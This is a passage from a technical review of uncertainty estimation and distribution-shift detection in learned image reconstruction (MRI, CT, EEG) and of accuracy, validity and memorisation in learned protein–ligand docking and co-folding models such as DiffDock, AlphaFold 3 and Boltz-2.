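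Guo and colleagues estimate the two terms by training a separate model for each. One model estimates the visible part of the image, which the measurements capture, and the other generates the null-space part from it. In a test on knee MRI with 25% of the frequencies measured, the total uncertainty rose with noise, while the intrinsic ambiguity stayed flat. It stayed flat because the method computes it from the true visible part and so never uses the noisy measurements. The test illustrates the split but does not show that the estimated ambiguity is correct.

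Their second experiment does check this. It reconstructs brain activity at 4,699 points from 60 electrodes on the scalp, so at least 4,639 dimensions lie in the null space. The researchers simulated one to three patches of activity per case and compared a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder as null-space models, using the same model for the visible part with both. The average reconstructions were almost equally good, with correlations to the true activity of 0.698 and 0.693.

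To check the ambiguity estimates, Guo and colleagues ranked the size of the true null-space part among 200 generated ones in each of 450 test cases. If the estimates were right, every rank would be equally likely. Instead, the true part tended to be smaller than the generated ones with the diffusion model and larger with the autoencoder, whose generated parts varied too little. The test cases came from the same kind of simulation as the training data, so distribution shift can't explain either failure.

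Both terms of the formula describe aleatoric uncertainty, so neither isolates the effect of shift, which makes the learned distribution itself wrong. The ranking test could expose such an error, but only with true images from the new population. The method also requires A to be known and linear.

### Reconstructing from different measurements

In *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) look for distribution shift without using the true images. They reconstruct the same object from several random sets of measurements. The correct image is the same for every set, so they treat disagreement among the reconstructions as a warning of shift.

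The model trained on images with equal pixels shows why this can work. For the image (3, 1), the model returns (3, 3) if the scanner measures only the first pixel and (1, 1) if it measures only the second. For the familiar image (2, 2), it returns (2, 2) in both cases.

The experiment used simulated CT scans of handwritten digits. The learned part was a proximal network, which nudges an image towards those in its training set. The reconstruction alternates between this nudge and a step that improves the fit to the measurements:

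1. v = x − ηAᵀ(Ax − y), where η is the step size.
2. New x = f(v), where f is the learned network.

Kim and Fridovich-Keil trained f only on images of the digit 0. They tested it on ten new images of each digit, with 11, 22 or 33 viewing angles, and drew ten random sets of measurements for each combination of image and number of angles. The detector had 22 pixels, so 11 angles gave 242 readings and 33 angles gave 726, compared with 784 pixels in each image.

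The average standard deviation across the ten reconstructions was lower for 0 than for the other digits. The gap was largest with 11 angles, where the reconstruction relies most on the learned network. The other digits also had larger reconstruction errors, though the network still reconstructed them better than a standard method with no learned component. The results appear only as graphs and images, without an AUROC, so it is unclear how reliably the method would flag a single scan.

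The test is small and lacks some controls. One network reconstructed all ten digits, and nobody checked whether 0 would become unstable for a network trained on another digit. The simulation also drew new measurements for each repeat, whereas a hospital would have to take subsets of a single scan, each with fewer measurements than the final reconstruction uses.

Instability can also occur without shift. When the true image is (3, 1), a model trained on (3, 1) and (1, 3) reconstructs it correctly if the scanner measures the first pixel, but returns (2, 2) if the scanner measures the sum of the pixels. Kim and Fridovich-Keil mention another false alarm, in which a familiar kind of image is flagged because it is noisier than the training images. Computing the instability requires no calibration set, but someone still has to choose the threshold for flagging an image.

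They also acknowledge that the method can't detect a shift that doesn't affect the measurements. If a scanner can measure only the sum of the two pixels, the model trained on equal pixels returns the same stable but wrong reconstruction, (2, 2), for (3, 1) every time.

### Locating shift with KLIP

An unfamiliar feature may be a small tumour in an otherwise ordinary scan. In *KLIP*, Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026) try to locate such features by scoring how strongly the measurements pull a reconstruction away from the model's prior. Their score is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this prior, p(x), to the distribution of images given the measurements, p(x | y).

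For a single pixel with mean 0 and variance 1, measured with noise of variance 1, this divergence is about y²/8 + 0.10, where y is the reading. A reading of 1 scores 0.22 and a reading of 4 scores 2.10. The score also depends on the scanner. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an average reading of 0 would score 1.81, so scores are comparable only between scans taken in the same way.

For a diffusion model, the divergence is a weighted sum over sampling steps of the squared magnitude of ∇ log p(y | x), the gradient that pulls the image toward the measurements. The sampler already estimates this gradient, so reconstructing and scoring a CT scan took 383 seconds, compared with 375 for reconstruction alone. KLIP computes the sum separately for each block of the image, and only over a chosen window of steps, so that the total for the whole scan doesn't hide a small tumour.

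Kheirandish and colleagues trained two diffusion models on abdominal CT scans of potential liver donors with healthy livers. They took 100 further scans, made a copy of each with a realistic artificial tumour, and simulated measurements from 24 angles. Each scan and its copy differ only in the tumour, so the general difficulty of a scan can't explain a difference in their scores. The table gives AUROCs for telling scans with tumours from healthy ones, and for telling tumour blocks from other blocks within a scan.

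| Diffusion model and score | Which scans have a tumour? | Where is the tumour? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image model, full divergence | 0.602 | 0.856 |
| Whole-image model, KLIP | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Patch-based model, full divergence | 0.545 | 0.672 |
| Patch-based model, KLIP | 0.502 | 0.732 |

With the whole-image model, KLIP was much better than the full divergence at picking out scans with tumours but only slightly better at locating the tumours. With the patch-based model, KLIP could not pick out the scans with tumours. Two established anomaly detectors also scored close to 0.5 at picking out these scans, although they used the true images instead of the measurements.

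KLIP needs no examples of the shift it is meant to find, but it does need a block size and a window of steps, which the researchers chose using artificial stars pasted into the scans. Choosing them with tumours instead would have raised the AUROC for picking out tumour scans from 0.78 to 0.87, but lowered it for stars from 0.86 to 0.68. The best settings therefore depend on the anomaly, as the best noise level does for SCOPED.

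The simulations also used the same A to create the measurements and to reconstruct the image, which isn't possible with real scanners. In a test on blurred photographs of faces with added scars, KLIP located the scars with an AUROC of 0.904 when the assumed blur was correct and 0.809 when it was a third as wide as the real blur.

A high score marks a place where the measurements conflict with the model's predictions. The reconstruction may still be correct there, because the measurements may have changed it enough to show the tumour. A low score doesn't guarantee a correct reconstruction either. Two images with identical measurements get the same score, apart from random variation between samples, so KLIP can't distinguish (3, 1) from (2, 2) when the scanner measures only the sum of the two values. The same limit applies to every detector that uses only the measurements.

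### Taking more measurements

New measurements can correct a null-space error even if its cause is unknown. If the scanner in the two-pixel example also measures the first pixel, the only image that fits is (3, 1), regardless of the model's training data. The new measurement has to provide information that the old ones didn't. Measuring the sum again only reduces the noise, which would help if the second term in Guo and colleagues' formula were the larger one.

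Each extra CT angle adds radiation and each extra MRI measurement adds time, so hospitals need to know when more are worth taking. Kim and Fridovich-Keil suggest continuing until the reconstructions become stable. Iagaru and colleagues offer a test for a specific doubt, such as whether a reconstruction has missed a cyst:

1. Take a cyst from another scan and place it in the reconstruction.
2. Keep only the null-space part of this change, so that the image still fits the measurements.
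3. Ask a radiologist whether the result looks like a real scan with a cyst.

In the two-pixel example, pasting in the cyst adds (2, 0) to the reconstruction (2, 2). The null-space part of that change is (1, −1), and adding only that part gives (3, 1). If (3, 1) is a realistic image, the measurements can't rule out the cyst, and another measurement may be worthwhile. If the cyst no longer looks like a cyst after step 2, the original measurements would have revealed one like it. The test works only for a known, linear A, and blending the edges of the pasted detail can slightly disturb the fit to the measurements.

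## Protein–ligand structure prediction, where both sources occur together

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. The attached molecule is called a ligand, and its pose is its position, orientation and shape in the pocket. X-ray crystallography can reveal the pose, but growing and measuring a crystal for every candidate drug takes a long time, so researchers also predict poses by computer.

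Docking programs start from a known protein structure and search for the best place to put the ligand. Co-folding models start from only the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and generate the positions of all the atoms together. Learned methods, many of which are diffusion models, can break rules of chemistry even on familiar proteins, and can misplace the ligand on a protein unlike those in training.

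### Accuracy and validity

The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted positions x̂ᵢ of the ligand's N atoms, leaving out hydrogen, and their positions xᵢ in the crystal structure:

RMSD = √((1/N) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²).

A pose usually counts as accurate if its RMSD is at most 2 Å. One ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Because the RMSD averages over all the atoms, a pose can meet this threshold and still be physically impossible. If 24 of a ligand's 25 atoms are in exactly the right place and the last is 5 Å from its correct position, the RMSD is only 1 Å, although the bond to that atom is more than twice its normal length.

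Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, therefore added a set of validity checks. The table shows the main ones.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Chemical identity | Same formula, bonds and handedness as the requested ligand |
| Bond lengths and angles | At most 25% outside the expected range |
| Flat rings | Every atom of an aromatic ring within 0.25 Å of a common plane |
| Strain | Energy at most 100 times the average of 50 computed shapes of the same ligand |
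| Distance from the protein | At least 75% of the sum of the two atoms' van der Waals radii (their sizes when not bonded) |
| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume |

Buttenschoen and colleagues chose tolerances that nearly all real structures satisfy, so their checks raise few false alarms on real data, unlike the first charge checker for crystals. The strain check, for example, rejects only one crystal ligand in each of their two test sets. Forbidding every clash would not have worked, because an earlier study had found clashes in 81 of 305 selected crystal structures.

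### The 2023 comparison

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five learned docking methods and two classical ones. DiffDock, a diffusion model, was the best of the learned methods. AutoDock Vina, a classical program, mostly satisfies the checks by construction, because it changes the ligand's shape only by turning its rotatable bonds and it penalises clashes with the protein.

The familiar test set, Astex Diverse, has 85 complexes, each a protein with its ligand. Of these, 47 appear in the database that supplied the methods' training data, and 67 of the proteins are nearly identical to one in it. The new set has 308 complexes released since 2021, none of which the learned methods had trained on. On the familiar set, the paper reports that 72% of DiffDock's poses were accurate and 47% were both accurate and valid. For Vina, the figures were 58% and 56%. On the new set, 12% of DiffDock's poses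 and 58% of Vina's were both accurate and valid. *TEMPL* (Fülöp, Šícho and Dehaen, 2025) reports that, without the validity checks, accuracy on the new set was 38% for DiffDock and 60% for Vina. Subtraction gives the other rows of the table.

| Result | DiffDock, familiar | DiffDock, new | Vina, familiar | Vina, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and valid | 47% | 12% | 56% | 58% |
| Accurate but invalid | 25% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
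| Inaccurate | 28% | 62% | 42% | 40% |

The first two rows show that DiffDock produced both valid poses and poses that violated constraints, on familiar and new inputs alike. Buttenschoen and colleagues note that it had the most valid poses of any learned method on the new set, but that few of them were accurate.

We can't fully apply the earlier accounting identity because the last row doesn't separate valid poses from invalid ones, so DiffDock's violation rate on the new set could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. But the share of requests that produced an accurate but invalid pose barely changed, so lost accuracy accounts for nearly all of the 35-point fall in the first row. Validity may have worsened too, since 35% of DiffDock's accurate poses were invalid on the familiar set and 68% on the new one.

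TankBind, another learned method, provides the clearest evidence that violations can occur on familiar inputs. It placed 50 of the 85 familiar ligands within 2 Å, but only 5 of those poses passed every check. It often got the ligand's handedness wrong.

Judging by Vina's results, the new complexes were not harder. Vina's share of accurate and valid poses rose by 2 points while DiffDock's fell by 35, a 37-point difference that difficulty doesn't explain. Gold, the other classical program, had its share fall from 64% to 55%, so using it as the reference would leave 26 points unexplained, which is still most of DiffDock's drop.

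However, DiffDock had to search the whole protein, while Vina searched a cube 25 Å wide around the ligand's true position. If the new proteins were larger or had more pockets, the task would have become harder for DiffDock alone. Buttenschoen and colleagues also compared results within the new set, grouping its proteins by how closely their sequences matched any protein in the training database. The classical programs did about equally well in every group, but the learned methods did worse on less similar proteins. When the best match was below 30%, the learned methods produced almost no poses that were both accurate and valid.

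### What energy minimisation repaired

Buttenschoen and colleagues then tried to repair the poses with a force field, a formula that estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. They held the protein still and moved the ligand's atoms to lower the energy until it stopped falling. This resembles projection, except that it searches for a nearby arrangement with low energy instead of the nearest valid one.

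Minimisation greatly increased the number of valid poses from four of the five learned methods, including DiffDock, but did not improve the poses from Vina and Gold. In one pose from Uni-Mol, another learned method, it flattened the rings and shortened a stretched bond, reducing the RMSD from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. Buttenschoen and colleagues conclude that the learned methods lacked some of the physics in the force field.

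DiffDock still did worse than both classical programs on the new set, and the table suggests this was because most of its poses were inaccurate. Repairing every accurate but invalid pose would have raised its score only from 12% to 38%. To raise it further, minimisation would have had to move some inaccurate poses to within 2 Å. Minimisation makes small adjustments, so a ligand in the wrong pocket will usually stay there, and removing its clashes makes the pose valid but leaves it inaccurate.

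### Co-folding models

The 2023 ranking is out of date. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that AlphaFold 3 reached about 81% accuracy on an updated version of the PoseBusters set, and over 93% when given the pocket's location. They report about 60% for Vina, which is also given the location. They describe two open models, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, as comparable to AlphaFold 3. Validity has also improved. Fülöp and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3's accurate poses, like Vina's, are rarely invalid.

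High benchmark accuracy doesn't show how much a model relies on similar complexes from its training data. Fülöp and colleagues measured how accurate predictions can be from copying alone. Their program, TEMPL, finds a known ligand that shares a large part of its structure with the new one and binds to a similar protein. It puts the shared atoms in the same place, tries many shapes for the rest, and keeps the shape that best overlaps the known ligand, without checking whether the new ligand fits the pocket.

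TEMPL placed only 8.9% of the PoseBusters ligands within 2 Å, but it succeeded 53% of the time when both the protein and the ligand closely resembled known ones. An accurate pose in a familiar pocket is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how molecules bind.

### Which kind of similarity matters

The Runs N' Poses benchmark measures how closely each test complex resembles the training data. It contains 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoffs, and its similarity score, as Hasyim explains in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), is

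maximum over training ligands k of cₖ · ½(Fₖ + Sₖ).

Here cₖ is the share of the amino acids around the test ligand that also surround training ligand k. Fₖ measures how well chemical features such as charged groups coincide, and Sₖ is the share of the test ligand's volume that lies inside ligand k. If cₖ, Fₖ and Sₖ are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the similarity is 0.64. The benchmark paper concludes that co-folding models largely memorise ligand poses.

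Two later studies found almost no link between similarity and accuracy. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) used unpublished crystal structures of 557 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, Boltz-2 placed 52%, and the classical program DOCK3.7 placed 41%. Accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled those already published.

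The study tested new ligands in a familiar pocket. Up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the models' training cutoffs. The models also rarely predicted unusual shapes of the protein. In 20 complexes, a loop near the pocket had moved by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 did not predict the movement in any of them. The study is good evidence that models can place new ligands in a familiar pocket, but it doesn't show how well they do with unfamiliar ones.

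Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x on 253 GPCR complexes from families absent from its training data. GPCRs are receptors in the cell membrane and common drug targets. The model predicted the receptors' overall shape well, but only 37% of its top-ranked ligand poses were within 2.5 Å of the crystal pose. It often put ligands that bind at a secondary site into the receptor's main pocket.

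Within this set, neither the receptor's nor the ligand's similarity to the training data predicted accuracy. But the researchers had already excluded the familiar families, so the comparison covers only part of the range of similarity.

The same study includes a comparison close to the familiarity test described earlier. Boltz-2, a newer version of the model, had 73 of the 253 complexes in its training data. It predicted ligand poses more accurately than the older version overall, but most of the improvement was on those 73. On the other 180, the two versions did not differ significantly. General improvements to the model should have helped both groups, so the added examples probably caused most of the gain. The gain did not clearly extend to related receptors.

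*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) compared 50 proteins that have no close relatives in a public database with 50 that have many. It used smina, a program derived from Vina, as a reference for difficulty. SigmaDock and DiffDock-L are learned docking methods.

| Method | No close relatives | Many relatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| smina | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| SigmaDock | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
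| DiffDock-L | 18% | 54% | 36 points |
| Boltz-2 without an alignment | 2% | 66% | 64 points |
| Boltz-2 with an alignment | 46% | 66% | 20 points |

Here the reference method, smina, does much worse on the isolated proteins, so difficulty probably explains part of every gap. SigmaDock's gap is barely larger than smina's. DiffDock-L's is 12 percentage points larger than smina's, but with only 50 proteins per group, that difference could be chance. The result also depends on how we adjust for difficulty. If difficulty reduced every method's success rate by the same proportion as smina's, DiffDock-L would have reached 39% on the isolated proteins, but it reached 18%.

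An alignment lists related protein sequences, many from other species, and helps a model infer a protein's shape. Giving Boltz-2 an alignment turned 22 of its 50 results on isolated proteins from failure to success and none from success to failure, which is too lopsided to be chance. The model, its training data and the test proteins stayed the same, so the missing alignment caused much of the deficit.

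Boltz-2 may also have trained on some of the proteins with few relatives, since all 100 complexes date from 2019 or earlier, before its training cutoff in 2023. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge that the number of relatives is only a proxy for exposure, and that their design can't separate memorisation from other kinds of difficulty that vary between families.

These results are consistent if familiarity with the pocket matters more than familiarity with the ligand. A new ligand in the Mac1 pocket can still bind much as earlier ones did, while the model has few examples to draw on for an isolated protein. No study both varied the two kinds of familiarity independently and controlled for difficulty, so this is a hypothesis.

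### Mutating the binding site

Masters and colleagues tested co-folding models by changing the binding pocket of CDK2, a protein that binds ATP. They replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains lie within 3.5 Å of ATP. In one version, all 11 became glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the pocket lost most of its contacts with ATP. In another, they became phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills the pocket. In the third, each became an amino acid very different in size and polarity from the original.

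The researchers ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on each version. They also simulated the mutated proteins with a force field to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Pocket | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | Close to the crystal pose (RMSD 0.2 to 2.2 Å) |
| Glycine | 0.42 | Nearly the same pose |
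| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Fully inside the pocket for two models, shifted but nearby for the others |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | Still in the pocket, with little change of pose |

Because CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the test on the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that none of the four models had trained on. Three models predicted nearly the correct pose for the original protein and predicted the same pose after each of the three changes. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, never predicted the correct pose.

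They then applied the three changes to 285 complexes from CASF-2016, a standard test set, using only AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the crystal pose before any change, and 42% to 52% matched it afterwards. If every pose that matched afterwards had also matched before, AlphaFold 3 kept between 54% and 67% of its correct poses and moved the ligand in the rest.

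In some predictions for the altered pockets, ligand atoms also overlapped protein atoms. Masters and colleagues conclude that the models place ligands using patterns in the sequence and overall structure rather than the physics of the interactions.

### What an unchanged pose can establish

That conclusion holds only if the correct prediction changes when the pocket does. For the glycine version of CDK2, the simulation suggests that an unchanged pose may be correct. ATP stayed bound with a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.61 for the original protein, because it keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocks the pocket.

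Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which should weaken its binding. In their simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still bound with a probability of 0.81, and the probability fell to 0.06 only with the second. Chai-1 moved the ligand away after the first methyl group. They describe this as the expected response, but given the simulations, Chai-1 apparently moved the ligand too early, and the other three models were right not to move it after the first change.

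The phenylalanine and dissimilar versions are stronger evidence because ATP did not stay in either pocket in simulation. But nobody has measured the structures of these mutated proteins. Replacing 11 amino acids could change how the protein folds, and the simulations had to start from an assumed structure.

Asking a co-folding model for a complex also assumes that the ligand binds. In *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, Lu and Huang (2026) point out that developers often train structure prediction models only on positive examples, in this case complexes that exist. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere and has no standard way to indicate that it doesn't bind. If the ligand doesn't bind, placing it in its usual pocket may be no worse than placing it anywhere else on the surface.

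Distribution shift is another possible explanation, because a pocket lined with 11 phenylalanines is unlike anything in nature. The models may have learned how ATP interacts with ordinary pockets but still default to a familiar pose in this one. A useful control would replace 11 amino acids far from the pocket. If the pose stayed accurate, that would show that unusual sequences alone do not disrupt the models, making it more likely that they underuse the pocket's chemistry.

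Masters and colleagues suggest that a search for related sequences and structures will probably return the same results for the mutated protein as for the original, so much of the model's input stays the same. The alignment that helped Boltz-2 on isolated proteins could therefore hide a mutation. Researchers could test this by removing the alignment or applying the same mutations to it.

An unchanged pose isn't in itself a constraint violation. In the glycine version of CDK2, ATP had no obvious clashes with the protein, so the output was valid whether or not it was correct. Overlapping atoms are violations, but they don't show that the model never learned to avoid overlap, because they appeared in pockets with little or no room for the ligand, and AlphaFold 3 rarely produces them on ordinary complexes. Masters and colleagues report the clashes case by case. Running the PoseBusters checks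 on the CASF predictions before and after each change would give the violation rates needed to attribute the clashes to the changes.

The experiments support the conclusion that co-folding models can return a familiar pose with high confidence after a change that, according to simulation, prevents binding. A chemist therefore shouldn't treat a confident pose as evidence that a ligand binds to a mutated protein. The experiments don't establish that the models have learned no physics.

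### Sampling the learned distribution

Hasyim estimated the probability that Boltz-2 assigns to each pose, including poses too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. The method repeatedly changes part of the random noise used to generate a structure, then accepts or rejects the new structure by a rule that favours rare poses. Reweighting the accepted structures recovers the model's own probabilities. The results bear on whether these models only memorise, although Hasyim did not mutate any pockets.

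The protein p38α has two pockets where the ligand 4-FPP can bind. In one experiment, when 4-FPP was the only ligand in the input, Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket with a probability of 99.97%. When the input also included a second ligand that occupies the main pocket, Boltz-2 put 4-FPP in the other pocket with a probability of 99.99%. Boltz-2 therefore correctly changed its prediction in response to an answer-changing edit. But its training data contained closely matching structures for both cases, so memorised examples could explain both predictions.

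Better evidence against pure memorisation comes from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that switches between a closed and an open shape. Boltz-2 generated a half-open shape that does not appear in its training data. This shape was at a local energy minimum under one force field, as a real intermediate should be, but not clearly under a second.

Boltz-2 also assigned badly wrong probabilities. EF-Tu is open in the crystal structure with GDP attached, but the model gave shapes close to that one a probability of only 0.0009%. It could generate the correct structure, but would almost never do so in ordinary use. The force field did not penalise the open shape enough to explain the low probability.

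Hasyim also examined three complexes from Runs N' Poses, identified by their codes in the Protein Data Bank:

- For 8A3A, the model's pose was correct and also close to a training example, so we can't tell whether it was memorised.
- For 8CJG, it gave the correct pose a probability of 74%, although that pose has very little similarity to the training data.
- For 8C3U, it found no correct pose. All the poses it generated were 20 to 28 Å away and resembled training examples far more than the crystal pose does.

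Three chosen cases can't show how common each outcome is. But the last one looks like copying and the second doesn't, so no single account explains all the model's predictions.

The 8CJG result also contains a constraint violation. In 60% of the structures around the correct pose, one part of the ligand was the mirror image of what the input specified. Mirror-image molecules can have different biological effects, but their atoms can be close enough to the right positions to keep the RMSD below 2 Å. In predictions of the antibiotic aurodox bound to EF-Tu, typically 5 of aurodox's 11 centres of handedness were mirrored. Hasyim sampled without Boltz-2's optional handedness corrections, so these rates describe what the network learned, not the results a user would get with the corrections on.

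Masters and colleagues chose the protein MEK1 because it was new to their models, but it is not a clean test for Boltz-2. Its crystal structure predates Boltz-2's training cutoff, and Hasyim thinks the model's accurate pose for MEK1 is probably memorised.

### What confidence scores detect

Co-folding models output estimates of their own accuracy. pLDDT estimates how accurately the model predicts the distances around each atom, on a scale from 0 to 100, and ipTM estimates how accurately it positions the molecules relative to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores come from a part of the network that developers train to predict the model's error.

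These scores are useful on ordinary complexes. For the Mac1 ligands, AlphaFold 3's pLDDT separated accurate poses from inaccurate ones with an AUROC of 0.76. For the GPCRs, more than 75% of poses with an ipTM above 0.95 were within 2.5 Å. Ligands that Boltz-1x had wrongly moved from a secondary site to the main pocket consistently had an ipTM below 0.80. Low ipTM values therefore marked some errors on unfamiliar receptors that a validity check could have missed.

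Confidence was much less useful for the mutated pockets. Masters and colleagues found that the share of unchanged poses was largely independent of AlphaFold 3's confidence. Lu and Huang's point about positive examples suggests a possible reason. The score may estimate how accurate a pose would be if the ligand binds, in which case it could stay high even when binding is impossible.

When a low score flags a pose, a developer still has to find out what is wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the docking programs they used, docked the ligands again. They excluded 114 GPCR complexes that Boltz-1x had predicted well and 55 in which it had put the ligand in entirely the wrong place. For 45 of the remaining 84, at least one of the top five docked poses was within 2.5 Å of the correct one, a more lenient test than checking only the top pose. In most of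 the cases where the simpler docking program failed, the correct pose would have clashed with the predicted protein, so the protein's shape was also wrong.

Comparing two co-folding models is a weaker check than it seems, because their errors can be correlated. Across the Mac1 ligands, the errors of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and DOCK3.7. Every method mispredicted the pose of one flexible ligand, yet AlphaFold 3's confidence in its wrong pose was 86 out of 100, and Chai-1's was 0.91 out of 1. Kim and colleagues suggest that the scores were high because the models had correctly placed a part of the ligand that resembles a piece of the molecule that normally binds in the same site.
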